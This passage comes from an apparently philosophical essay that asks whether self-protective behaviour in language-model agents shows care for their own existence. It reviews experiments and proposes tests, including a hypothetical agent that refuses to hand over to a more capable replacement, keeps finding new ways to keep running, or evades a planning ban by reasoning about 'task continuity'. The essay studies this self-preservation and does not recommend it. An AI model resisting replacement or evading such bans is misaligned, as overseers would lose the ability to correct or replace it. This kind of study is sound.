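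The instructions were also unclear. The prompt for the treasure task contained an instruction to fetch the treasure, followed by "however" and a statement that the creature would die if it stepped on the poison. A model could reasonably read this as a warning not to go. The pain study's prompt also gave the goal first, then introduced the penalty in a sentence beginning with "However". In the energy simulation, the prompt listed each creature's age as "steps survived" and included a request for its "thoughts and feelings", which suggests that survival matters and that the creature should have feelings about it. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) leaves even less room for a spontaneous instinct, because its prompt gave the agents survival as their primary goal.

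Better experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could tell the creature that the treasure matters more than its life and see whether it still turns back. They could also tell it that a second creature will certainly collect the treasure if the first one stops, then offer it a way to stay alive that makes the second creature less likely to succeed. A creature that protects itself only for the sake of the treasure should refuse the offer.

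Self-protective behaviour is currently weak evidence that a language model cares about its existence, because we would expect much of the same behaviour from a model that didn't. According to the survival thesis, such behaviour is not care. A simulated creature's energy is a number in a program, and the model controlling the creature is unharmed when that number reaches zero. A defender of the thesis can therefore accept all these results. Anyone who takes them as evidence of care must either show that the model has a bodily stake or reject step 4.

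### When a means becomes an end

Self-protection that begins as a means to a goal might not remain only a means. *Existential Indifference* (2026), which argues for building AI with no preference for its own continued existence, describes how a capable system could come to value continuing to exist because doing so serves its goals. That value could be "so robust it functions like a terminal value", meaning something valued for its own sake. If a machine protected itself whatever its goal was, we might have little reason to keep calling its survival a mere means.

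However, a thing can be useful for nearly every goal and still be only a means. Almost everyone wants money, whether for rent, travel or a new roof, but that doesn't make it an end in itself. It becomes one for a miser, who won't spend his money even on what he most wants to buy. Similarly, if agents with a thousand different goals all protected themselves, each might do so only to achieve its own goal.

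*Existential Indifference* considers forbidding a system to use its own existence in its planning, but admits that the system might evade the ban by reasoning about "task continuity" instead. For an agent with a task, "task continuity" may be the more accurate description, because the agent is trying to protect the task.

A single agent would provide different evidence if it kept protecting itself when this no longer served its goal. Suppose the server agent knows that it has a 0.9 chance of achieving its goal and that a replacement has a 0.95 chance, but it refuses to hand over. It gives up a 5-point better chance of success in order to keep running. If it did the same after its operators had given it other goals, and when it had no task left to finish, the best explanation might be that it valued its own continuation at least as much as those 5 points. It could still be acting out of habit,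 like someone who goes back to check a door she knows is locked. But if it also found new ways to keep running when the old ones failed, and arranged its other plans around them, there would be good reason to count survival among its final ends.

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, doubts that behaviour can reliably show whether an agent wants to survive for its own sake or needs to survive for something else, because both kinds of agent will act alike in most situations. He tried to tell them apart with a statistical model that looks for hidden patterns in records of agents' states, actions and rewards. On simple simulated agents whose objectives he had set himself, the method was right every time in the main evaluation, but it wrongly flagged 40% of one group of control agents. It also could not separate two agents that left identical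 records. The successor test avoids this difficulty by creating a situation in which the two kinds of agent should act differently.

Even if an agent came to want survival for its own sake, a defender of the survival thesis could deny that it cared in the required sense. An agent can want to continue without having a body that depends on its own activity, as machines with survival as a built-in goal show. But this reply allows that an agent with no bodily stake could want something for its own sake, which steps 3 and 4 together rule out. To keep both steps, the defender would have to say that the agent's wish to survive is not really its own, however steadily the agent acts on it and whatever else it gives up to keep running.
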